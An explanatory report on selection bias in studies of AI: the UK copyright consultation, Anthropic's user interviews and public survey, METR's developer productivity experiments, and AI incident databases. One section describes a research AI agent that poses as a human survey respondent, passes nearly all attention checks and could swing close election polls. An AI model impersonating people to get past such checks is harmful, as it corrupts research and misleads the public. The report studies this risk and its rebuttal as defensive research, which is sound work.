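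### What the consultation was for

On the page for its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* consultation, the UK government invited "anyone with an interest in these issues" to give views and provide evidence on the economic impact of the proposals. It was seeking information, not holding a vote, and self-selection is useful for that purpose. A random sample of 1,000 adults would contain few people who know how music licensing works or what happens when a web crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) ignores a site's instructions.

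The responses on option 3 show what such people can contribute. Creators argued that the opt-out would be impractical, because copies of a work can appear on many websites and small creators lack the time to protect them all. The Creators' Rights Alliance thought protecting large volumes of work would be impossible. Several AI developers also opposed option 3, arguing that if opting out were easy, rights holders would withdraw so many works that the exception would achieve little.

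Creators expected too few works to be opted out, and developers expected too many. These predictions conflict, but each identifies a way the policy could fail. Respondents also raised practical problems that the government would have to solve whichever prediction was right. A researcher at University College London asked whether an opt-out could take effect after a developer had already used the work, and OpenAI worried about having to repeat legal checks before every new training run. As with reports of harm, one good submission is enough to establish that such a problem exists.

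The absence of some respondents still matters, because officials cannot weigh arguments they don't receive. The UK government acknowledged that the AI users who replied might not represent all the sectors that use AI. According to its impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published alongside the March report, 25% of UK firms had adopted some form of AI by January 2026. Many of these firms could be affected if strict licensing rules led developers to delay products or leave the UK market, but they had less reason than a songwriter or an AI company to follow a copyright consultation.

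Specialist surveys did not solve this problem. The impact assessment cites a musicians' society whose survey found that 99% of creators said AI companies had scraped their work without consent. It also cites a survey by an artists' rights organisation in which 22% said their work had been used for AI training and 63% were unsure. Differences in membership, questions and response patterns could all contribute to the gap. It is plausible that so many were unsure, because developers disclose little about their training data and most creators have no way to check. CCIA's *UK AI Ecosystem Poll Shows The Importance Of Copyright And AI Regulation* reports that 99% of 500 people working in the UK's AI sector thought AI development relied on mining publicly available data. Each survey describes how one interested group sees the issue, and neither 99% figure measures the economic effect of changing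 the law.

### What the government did next

On 18 March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out. It cited the strong views expressed in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and in other countries' laws. It also declined to pursue option 2 for the time being.

The government did not adopt option 1 either, although 81% of respondents had asked for it. It accepted that existing copyright law should stay in place for now and proposed to work on best practice for disclosing training data. But it decided against extending UK copyright rules to models trained abroad, because some developers might withdraw their products from the UK. This outcome makes more sense if officials used the responses to find weaknesses in each option than if they counted them as votes.

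The consultation gave the government good grounds for doubting option 3. It showed that many of the people who would have to use the opt-out considered it unworkable, and that some of the developers the option was meant to help did not want it. The strength of creators' opposition also mattered because the scheme would depend on their cooperation. The responses could not establish how much money creators would lose or how much the wider economy would gain. The impact assessment put no monetary value on any option's costs and benefits and named no preferred option. To fill some of the gaps, the government commissioned research on how creative businesses license their work to AI companies, and planned to use a separate survey of AI adoption to study how copyright affects firms across the economy.

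## Interviews with 81,000 Claude users and a survey of 52,000 Americans

The UK government could not compare the responses to its consultation with the views of people who did not respond, because nobody had asked those people to choose between the same four options. Two studies by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, allow a better comparison of hopes and fears about AI. In late 2025 Anthropic interviewed tens of thousands of Claude users, and at about the same time it had the polling firm YouGov survey nearly 52,000 Americans, including people who never used AI.

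### From every account to 80,508 interviews

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot site, Claude.ai, to an interview. A version of Claude asked a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, analyses 80,508 of these interviews, from 159 countries.

Inviting everyone did not make the sample representative, even of Claude users. People who had tried Claude and given up on it were unlikely to see the invitation that week. According to an Anthropic help page, the interviewer ran only on free and individual paid accounts, so people who used Claude only through an employer's account could not take part.

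Anthropic then discarded some responses, including those from people who did not answer the question about their concerns. The Particle.news summary *Anthropic’s 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity* gives the number of responses before filtering as 112,846, so Anthropic kept about 71%.

The filtering alone could have changed the results noticeably. Among the interviews Anthropic kept, 22.3% raised a concern about jobs or the economy. If none of the 32,338 discarded respondents shared that concern, the figure for everyone who responded would be 16%, and if all of them did, it would be 45%. Neither extreme is likely, and some of the discarded responses may have been blank or unusable. This range also excludes account holders who did not accept the invitation, who were probably the majority. If there were ten million accounts, for example, 112,846 responses would be a response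 rate of 1.1%, close to that of the Delphi-Facebook vaccination survey.

### Hopes first, then fears

The interviewer began by asking what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. The most common kind of answer, from 19%, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. The interviewer then asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and 81% said yes. It asked only afterwards whether AI could be developed in ways that went against the person's vision or values.

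In reply to that last question, 27% mentioned unreliability, such as invented facts, 22% mentioned jobs and the economy, and 22% mentioned a loss of human control over decisions. About 11% had no concerns. Anthropic also had Claude rate the overall attitude in each interview, and Claude rated 67% as positive.

These results probably overstate how well AI has served people in general. Anthropic notes that the interviewees were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that asking about hopes first may have led them to focus on the positive. The 81% could also include people whom AI helped once and misled many times, since they could truthfully say that it had taken a step.

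Anthropic argues that the order of the questions cannot fully explain the link between people's hopes and fears. People who valued AI's emotional support, for instance, were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Across five such pairs of hopes and fears, the overlap ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times what chance would produce. If question order had caused the overlap, Anthropic says, it should have been roughly the same for every pair. This is a reasonable defence of the link, but it doesn't apply to the overall level of hope or fear. Asking about fears first might have produced the same links and more worry throughout.

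The rules for classifying answers also affected the results. Claude sorted the interviews into categories and found the theme of unreliability in 27% of them when it counted only answers to the question about concerns, and in 37% when it counted mentions anywhere in the conversation. Both figures come from the same interviews, so selection doesn't explain the ten-point difference.

Anthropic writes that "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively", which is more than the interviews can support. About 23,000 interviewees lived in North America and only about 2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa. Weighting the study's twelve regions equally would raise the figure only slightly, to about 69%, since attitudes did not differ much between regions. Regional weighting also cannot account for the views of people who have never used Claude, because none were interviewed.

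### A survey that reached non-users

Anthropic designed its second study, the Anthropic Public Record, partly to reach people who did not use AI. It published the first results in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025, drawing them from its online panel of people who have signed up to take surveys.

YouGov surveyed 52 samples, one each for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and aimed for about 1,000 people in most of them. It set quotas for age, gender, education, and race and ethnicity within each sample. Anthropic weighted the results by the same traits and by state.

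The published margin of error for the whole country is 0.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of only about 27,000 people would have the same margin, so the unequal weights appear to have roughly halved the effective sample size. The random error is still very small, but as with the vaccination surveys, the margin does not account for any difference between people who join online panels and people who don't.

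Job loss was the most common fear in every state, and 64% of respondents were worried about it. The next most common fears were cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves), at 56%, and misinformation, at 52%. About 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about it.

### Why 22% and 64% cannot be subtracted

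The job figure for Claude users is 42 points lower than the public's, but the two studies measured worry in very different ways, so the gap is not good evidence that Claude users worry far less about jobs.

YouGov showed respondents a list of 20 possible harms, asked them to flag each one that concerned them personally, and then asked how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who chose any level above the lowest. A person who had never thought about AI and jobs could see the item, feel slightly uneasy and be counted in the 64%. The interviewees saw no list, so they were counted in the 22% only if they thought of jobs themselves when asked what might conflict with a vision they had just described. Someone who had wished for help with a family calendar might not think of unemployment then, even if it worried them a lot at other times.

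Other fears show the same difference. Misinformation came up in 14% of the interviews, compared with 52% in the survey, and the loss of thinking skills in 16%, compared with 56%. The categories don't match exactly, but all three survey figures are about three to four times the interview figures. This is what we would expect if people report more worries of every kind when they are shown a list.

Anthropic has published two other figures on the same subject. One comes from Anthropic (2025), an earlier test of the AI interviewer, in which the company recruited professionals through websites that pay people for small online tasks and interviewed them about AI at work. The other comes from Anthropic (2026), a report on how people use Claude, for which the company surveyed users in April 2026 and asked them to forecast the next 12 months.

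| Who answered | What counted as worry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 51,993 Americans on YouGov's panel | Any level of worry about job loss, chosen from a list of harms | 64% |
| 1,000 professionals in the test of the interviewer | Anxiety about AI's effect on their own future, in an interview about work | 55% |
| 80,508 Claude users | Jobs or the economy, raised in reply to an open question | 22% |
| Claude users in the April 2026 survey | Losing their own job within a year is likely or very likely | 10% |

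Even the 10% overstates fear of AI, because the question covered losing a job for any reason. Of the people who thought job loss was likely, 38% gave AI as a cause, which is about 4% of all respondents. A writer could therefore cite studies by the same company to put the share of people worried about AI and jobs anywhere from 4% to 64%.

The public survey allows a rough estimate of how much of the 42-point difference comes from who answered. In the interviews, 24.6% of North Americans raised jobs or the economy, so comparing people on the same continent reduces the difference to about 39 points. In the survey, people who used AI at work every day were 10 points less worried than the public as a whole. If the North American interviewees resembled those daily users, selection would account for about 10 of the 39 points and the method of questioning for most of the other 29. This assumption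 is loose, since many Claude users don't use AI at work every day and only some Claude users volunteered. Still, the estimate suggests that the method of questioning contributed more to the difference than selection did.

### Selection inside the public survey

Comparisons within the Public Record avoid this problem because everyone saw the same list. Of the people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. A pollster who asked the same question but reached only daily users would have reported 54% instead of the public's 64%. The error for cognitive dependency would also have been 10 points, because 46% of daily users worried about it, compared with 56% of the public.

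Anthropic suggests that experience with AI may make people less afraid, because they learn to work with it or discover its limits. Alternatively, people who fear AI may avoid it. The distinction matters for judging whether using AI reduces fear, but the polling error is the same size either way.

Weighting such a poll by education might make its estimate less accurate. Heavy AI users are more likely than other Americans to have been to college, so an analyst would normally give the graduates among them less weight. But in the public survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more likely to worry about job loss than people with a high school education or less. If the same is true among daily users, giving graduates less weight would push the estimate below 54%, further from the national figure.

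A pollster could not have inferred non-users' views from patterns among users either. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that people who reported larger speedups in their work were more likely to say that AI threatened their own job, although those whom AI had slowed down were also worried. Non-users were the most worried group in the public survey, though an analyst with only the interviews might reasonably have guessed that people who get nothing from AI have little to fear from it. The two results are compatible because the interview finding is about threats to people's own jobs, while the survey measured worry about job loss in general.

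Selection affects some questions more than others. About 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and in their personal lives. They were more often young, male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early users of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. They worried less than the public about every harm on the list. They also trusted every institution more, including AI companies, and were much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop.

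Yet 74% of the heavy users wanted the government to be involved in AI, close to the 71% of the whole public. Their preferences in eight specific areas, such as privacy and child safety, also nearly matched everyone else's. A survey of this group alone would therefore have given a badly wrong estimate of how worried Americans are but a roughly correct one of their support for regulation. In terms of Meng's formula, heavy use of AI was correlated with worry but hardly at all with support for a government role, which nobody could have known from the heavy users' answers alone.

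In the survey, fear was also a poor guide to who is affected. Only about a fifth of the 56% who worried about depending on AI said they would feel significant disruption if it disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of the 44% who did not worry. By these figures, more than half of the people who rely heavily on AI are not worried about relying on it, so an inquiry that asked worried people to come forward would miss most of them.

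### Later surveys of Claude users

Anthropic has since improved its recruitment by inviting a random sample of users, instead of all of them, to its April 2026 survey. It also linked about 9,700 people's answers to records of how they used Claude. Anthropic still describes the survey as unrepresentative of the general population. Invited users could decline, and the analysis left out anyone with fewer than five recent sessions.

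Women made up 12% of the linked sample. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, which employ 4% of American workers. But those occupations' share of Claude use is also close to 30%, so the survey may describe frequent users fairly well. Like the interviews, it misses people who tried Claude and found it useless.

A study that follows people over time can also lose some of them between surveys. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published in December, found that Claude users' approach to AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them (28%) again in September. Just under 70% said life was going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public. If people who were struggling or had left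 Claude were less likely to answer the second time, any change in wellbeing between surveys would look better than it was.

### The benchmark also consists of volunteers

The Public Record is a much better guide to public opinion than the interviews, but unlike the official count of vaccinations, it relies on people who chose to join YouGov's panel and can answer online. Anthropic's weights did not adjust for how much people used AI, and people who take online surveys probably use it more than others of the same age and education.

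If the panel had too many daily users and too few non-users, by 10 percentage points each, correcting that would raise the national share who are worried from 64% to 65.6%, because a tenth of the sample's weight would move from a group with 54% worried to one with 70% worried. That increase is nearly three times the published margin of error, but it would not change anyone's view of the result. A larger error would have to come from differences within these groups, for instance if non-users who join panels are more relaxed about technology than non-users who don't.

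The two studies are most convincing where they agree despite their different samples. In the interviews, teachers and other educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average person to report seeing thinking skills decline, presumably in their students. In the public survey, educators were the occupation second most worried about cognitive dependency, after people in arts and design. Enthusiasm for Claude may have shaped the interview sample but cannot explain the survey result. Teachers therefore seem unusually concerned, although neither study measured whether students' thinking had got worse.

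### Careless answers and rare behaviour

Some people who join paid survey panels want to finish quickly, and some lie to qualify for more surveys. Their answers barely change a figure like 64% but can badly distort an estimate of something rare.

Suppose 4% of respondents click at random and say yes to half of all yes-or-no questions. If 64% of the careful respondents are worried about job loss, the survey will show 63.4%. If 1% of the careful respondents have been harmed by a chatbot, the survey will show almost 3%, and two-thirds of the people who reported harm will have clicked at random. Random clicking pushes every result towards 50%, and it moves results far from 50% the most. Voluntary surveys can therefore exaggerate a rare harm even when the people harmed are no more eager to answer than anyone else.

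Small groups of respondents have the same weakness. If half of those careless 4% had claimed to use AI daily at work and at home, they would make up a third of the 6% of respondents in that group, and their random answers would hide the group's real views. But the group has twice the usual share of early adopters, which suggests that most of its members answered seriously.

It is hard to establish how common bad answers are. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites an estimate by Research Defender, a data quality firm, that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent. Raw responses include many bad ones that polling firms remove before publishing. Research Defender also sells protection against fraud, so it has an interest in a high number.

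Polling firms look for careless respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, and with questions that nobody can honestly answer yes to, such as whether they have ever visited the moon. Firms that rely on these checks assume that a bad respondent is a person in a hurry or a simple program.

### AI systems that pass the checks

Westwood built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person, and tested it on 20 attention checks taken from published research. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have been to the moon. It also usually declined tasks that researchers had hoped would expose it, such as reciting the US Constitution, which is easy for an AI model and hard for most people.

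Such an agent would probably distort surveys differently from a careless human. It generates plausible answers for someone of a given age, education and party, so it would rarely report an unusual experience by accident. It also refused to agree with two statements on a psychological scale measuring desire for chaos, which Westwood attributes to the model's safety training. A survey full of such respondents might understate the rare or embarrassing harms that random clicking would overstate.

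Westwood also calculated how many fake respondents it would take to change the result of an election poll. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each, between 10 and 52 would have been enough to put the other candidate ahead. So few were needed because the race was close. In a poll of the same size where 64% of respondents feared job loss, adding 52 fake respondents who all claimed to fear it would raise the result only to about 65%.

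Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that none of this shows AI answers to be common in real surveys. They separate three things that they think the debate has mixed up:

- A human respondent asks a chatbot for help with an answer.
- An AI agent completes a survey after a person gives it the link.
- An AI agent works inside a survey panel without human help, keeping up an account and taking part again and again.

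Westwood demonstrated the second. Rothschild and colleagues say the third is much harder, because recruitment platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch check people's devices and track each account's behavior over time. An agent that passes every question in a single survey could still fail those checks. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so other researchers cannot check the results. A later paper by Westwood and a co-author reported a contamination rate, but Rothschild and colleagues think it is too high, because there is no sign that the pair first applied the usual methods for removing AI-assisted answers.

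The reply has five authors, two of whom disclose ties to Prolific. One works there and the other used to advise it. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026, and the authors then released it themselves.

Their main point still holds. Westwood's experiment shows that a certain kind of false answer is possible, but not how often it occurs, and Westwood concedes that "we lack a precise metric of the scope of the problem". But the experiment also makes high pass rates on attention checks less reassuring. If an agent can pass nearly all the standard checks, a survey in which almost everyone passed them could still contain many AI answers.

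The best available figure is for the mildest form of the problem, AI use by real people. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions, though many may have used it only to tidy up their wording. For the more serious forms, Rothschild and colleagues call for researchers to test whether autonomous agents can keep up accounts on working panels, in large enough numbers to change results without being noticed.

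## METR's experiments on whether AI speeds up programmers

Experiments usually rely on random assignment rather than the random selection used in surveys. Random assignment divides the people or tasks already in the experiment into comparable groups, so it can't correct for those that never entered. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when it tested whether AI tools make programmers faster.

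### The trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first experiment. METR recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which averaged about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

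Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. These results apply to early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and to programmers who knew their code extremely well.

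The coin flip came after the developers had listed their tasks, so nobody could save easy tasks for one condition. But selection could still happen earlier, when people decided whether to join and what to list, or later, if they left tasks unfinished. Unfinished tasks don't seem to have mattered much. Developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who completed everything were slowed by 21%. Recruitment was harder to check. Becker and colleagues acknowledged that heavy AI users might have stayed away, although nobody gave this reason at the time. After the trial, one participant said they were unlikely to join another because they didn't want to give up AI on half of their work.

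### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers were adopting AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out long coding tasks with little supervision. METR (2026) published the results the following February. The 57 participants included 10 of the original 16 developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR paid them $50 an hour.

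| Developers | Period | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February–June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned | from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is still larger than random error would usually produce, at a little over two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. However, the first result comes from 16 people and the second from only the 10 of them who came back.

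Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, noticed people sharing the follow-up as proof that AI made developers 18% more productive, which METR had not claimed. Based mostly on talking to participants, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

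Some developers turned the study down because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. When asked to return, one member of the original group was "torn" between wanting to help and liking AI too much. METR concluded that it was systematically missing the developers with the highest expectations of AI, which probably made its estimate of the time saved too low.

In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR therefore had no measurements for many of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most, and it thinks this also pushed the estimate down. We can't tell from the share of developers who withheld tasks what share of tasks they withheld. METR's impression was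 that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias.

METR thinks the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to both problems, although it attributes most of the increase in selection to higher expectations of AI. Because METR paid by the hour, people earned more on tasks that took longer without AI, but the new rate compensated them much less for the extra time. The cut would therefore have lowered the estimate too. It also makes the two experiments harder to compare, because nobody knows how many of those who refused at $50 would have accepted $150.

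AI agents made it hard to measure how long a task took. When a developer does something else while an agent runs, it is unclear how much time to record. Counting the whole wait makes AI look too slow, while counting only the time spent typing instructions makes it look too fast. METR called the recorded times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, but did not say whether they were too high or too low. In a separate note on its own staff's work, METR (2026) argued that assigning tasks one at a time may understate AI's effect, since some of the benefit may come from running agents in parallel.

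Another problem, which METR judged less severe, was that some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. One developer finished none of theirs. This made the finished tasks in the two groups less comparable. If developers mostly abandoned the tasks that were slowest by hand, the average time for the remaining no-AI tasks would be too low, and AI would seem to save less time than it did.

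METR therefore considered its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's effect on these developers. METR was judging the direction of the selection error, so random error could still have made the estimate too high. Becker and colleagues had warned that people who rely on AI may get worse at programming without it, and *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this has already happened to many engineers. If so, the experiment correctly measures how much speed developers would lose today by giving up AI, but it exaggerates how much faster they are than before they had it.

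### What withheld tasks do to the average

An invented example shows how large this error can be. A developer has 100 tasks that would each take her the same time without AI. She submits 70, on which AI saves 4% of her time, and withholds 30, on which it would have saved 50%. Even a perfectly run trial would measure a saving of only 4%, while the average over all her tasks is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 18%. The error is about 14 percentage points, and as with a voluntary survey, adding more developers with the same habits would not reduce it.

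The answer depends heavily on things METR could not observe. If the developer withheld only 10 tasks, the average saving would be 8.6%. If she withheld 30 and each would have taken three times as long by hand as the others, AI would save about 30% of her total working time.

The 50% is the most doubtful number in the example. Developers withhold tasks based on how much time they expect AI to save, and the developers in the first trial expected AI to help when it slowed them down. If their expectations had no relation to the time AI really saves, withholding tasks would not bias the estimate.

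There is some evidence that developers' expectations help predict how much time AI saves them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's public data and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because it gave a larger difference, so the true relation may be weaker. METR's first trial gives little support to the idea that heavy users gain more. Developers with up to 50 hours' experience of Cursor were slowed about as much as beginners. The only developer with more experience worked faster with AI, but another later reported having had over 100 hours, and including that person's tasks reduces the estimated gain for the more experienced group to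 roughly zero.

TFD also tries to estimate the time saving the follow-up would have found if no tasks or developers had been missing. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It also assumes that the missing tasks would have shown the extra saving found on tasks with high forecasts, and that the missing developers would have matched the participant with the largest estimated gain, 25%. Averaging these assumed savings with the observed results gives a saving of about 20%.

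TFD makes clear that this isn't a true bound. Assuming that half the tasks were missing is generous, given METR's view that selection affected only a minority of them. But the missing tasks could have larger savings than any group of tasks in the data, especially if many of them resembled the one that would take 2 hours instead of 20. A worst-case range, like the one for election polls, would have no limit on the pessimistic side, because a tool can slow a task down by any amount.

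### Self-reports and success stories

Voluntary reports of how much AI helps tend to overstate the benefit, but selection is only part of the reason. The 16 developers in the first trial thought AI had reduced the time they took by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Selection among them cannot explain this misjudgment, because all 16 were measured.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. For comparison, the 18% time saving among returning developers means they worked about 1.2 times as fast. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR recruited others through social media and its staff's contacts. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so if heavy users were also more likely to answer, the survey overstates the typical gain.

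METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that these employees knew about the earlier trial and corrected for overconfidence. Selection could also have contributed. Employees responded at a much higher rate than strangers did, so their group probably included a smaller share of people who answered because AI had impressed them.

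METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about the value of their work. It could inspect public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two more and had too little information about another two. The last person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value.

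Gains in speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might spend an hour using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken two days by hand, but might never have built it without AI. METR (2026) argues that the gain in value should lie between the gain on the tasks people did before AI and the gain on the tasks they do now. The survey results fit this pattern. Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times, well below their gain in speed.

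METR found an even wider range when it analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the resulting speed-ups ran from about 1.5 to 13 times. The transcripts include only tasks people had chosen to use AI for, which is almost the reverse of the selection in the follow-up trial. In the invented example, the saving would be 50% in transcripts of the 30 withheld tasks and 4% in the trial, compared with an average of about 18% across all tasks. METR treats its figures as a soft upper limit. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall.

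Companies also choose which successes to publish. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses standard economic models to argue from this figure that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. The amount of code written may be a misleading measure of productivity. In METR's first trial, developers with access to AI took longer to finish their tasks, even though they wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task. The difference in the amount of code was not statistically significant.

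Surveys generally find larger gains than experiments do, partly because most of the surveys came later, when the tools were much better. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier.

### Experiments that lose fewer people

METR proposed several ways to continue, including shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Developers would go without AI for less time, so fewer should refuse to take part or hold tasks back. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would decline to take part, and the estimates would be less precise.

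Giving everyone the same task removes the withholding problem, although the task may not resemble participants' normal work. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run trials of this kind for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), and list standardised task libraries among the emerging solutions. Studies can also recruit beyond enthusiasts. The UK AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* (2026) describes a pilot study of workplace tasks that aimed for a representative sample of the UK workforce.

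METR's remaining proposals were better questionnaires, tests of AI agents working alone, and records of how developers use AI in practice. Some of those records are telemetry, data that a product automatically sends to its maker. Telemetry doesn't depend on developers choosing which tasks to submit, and it can capture burdens on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the company Faros collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but code review time and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster than the gains. Without a randomly assigned comparison group, though, it is hard to tell how much of either change AI caused.

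METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants all spent eight hours on the same task, making a script for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removed that reason for refusing to take part. But the result measures one AI model's advantage over another on a single task, and METR cannot infer from it how much either model helps compared with no AI.

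The same month, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not run a trial of developers. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

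This approach doesn't require developers to agree to give up AI, but the company must agree to open its records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but outside readers cannot check how well that evidence supports the estimate.

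## What gets into public databases of AI incidents

The people who run public databases of AI incidents collect accounts of harm that are already public, mostly news stories. They don't need anyone's permission, whereas METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to study the company's records. But an account becomes public only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and tells others, so these databases have selection effects of their own.

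### How the two main databases grow

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post about a possible incident to the AI Incident Database. Human editors decide whether each submission qualifies and group reports of the same event under one incident number. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to read, while some set up keyword alerts or search for stories in other languages.

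In spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents. It had received 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 (84%) and an unknown number of anonymous people had sent the rest. The named contributors averaged 40 submissions each, but submissions are much more concentrated than this average suggests. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The most prolific were current or former editors of the database.

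The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, fills its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the events that the service has tagged with AI concepts, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".
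2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, hazards, where it plausibly could have, and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them.

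The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as separate events. A lawsuit or trial often comes months after the harm, so one death can produce several entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots were linked to self-harm and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, three individual cases remained.

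In spring 2026 the OECD's monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By 5 December 2026 the OECD website showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined. The AI Incident Database grows much more slowly, though its *Large language model developers* page now includes an incident numbered 1783.

These totals are a poor guide to how many separate events occurred. In September 2026, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined records from both databases and a similar one, AIAAIC, for *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). After they screened the OECD's records and merged duplicates, 6,129 incidents remained that only the monitor had recorded. That was a third fewer than the monitor's own count in spring, even though the monitor had grown since then.

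Entries also differ in how much harm they represent. In summer 2026 the AI Incident Database added one entry for a voice-cloning scam that cost a man in Washington state $13,000 and one for a report that the chat platform Discord had wrongly banned more than 8,000 users.

### Six stages between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six stages:

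1. **Detection:** the harm occurs and somebody can notice it.
2. **Attribution:** somebody recognises that an AI system was responsible.
3. **Recording:** somebody makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

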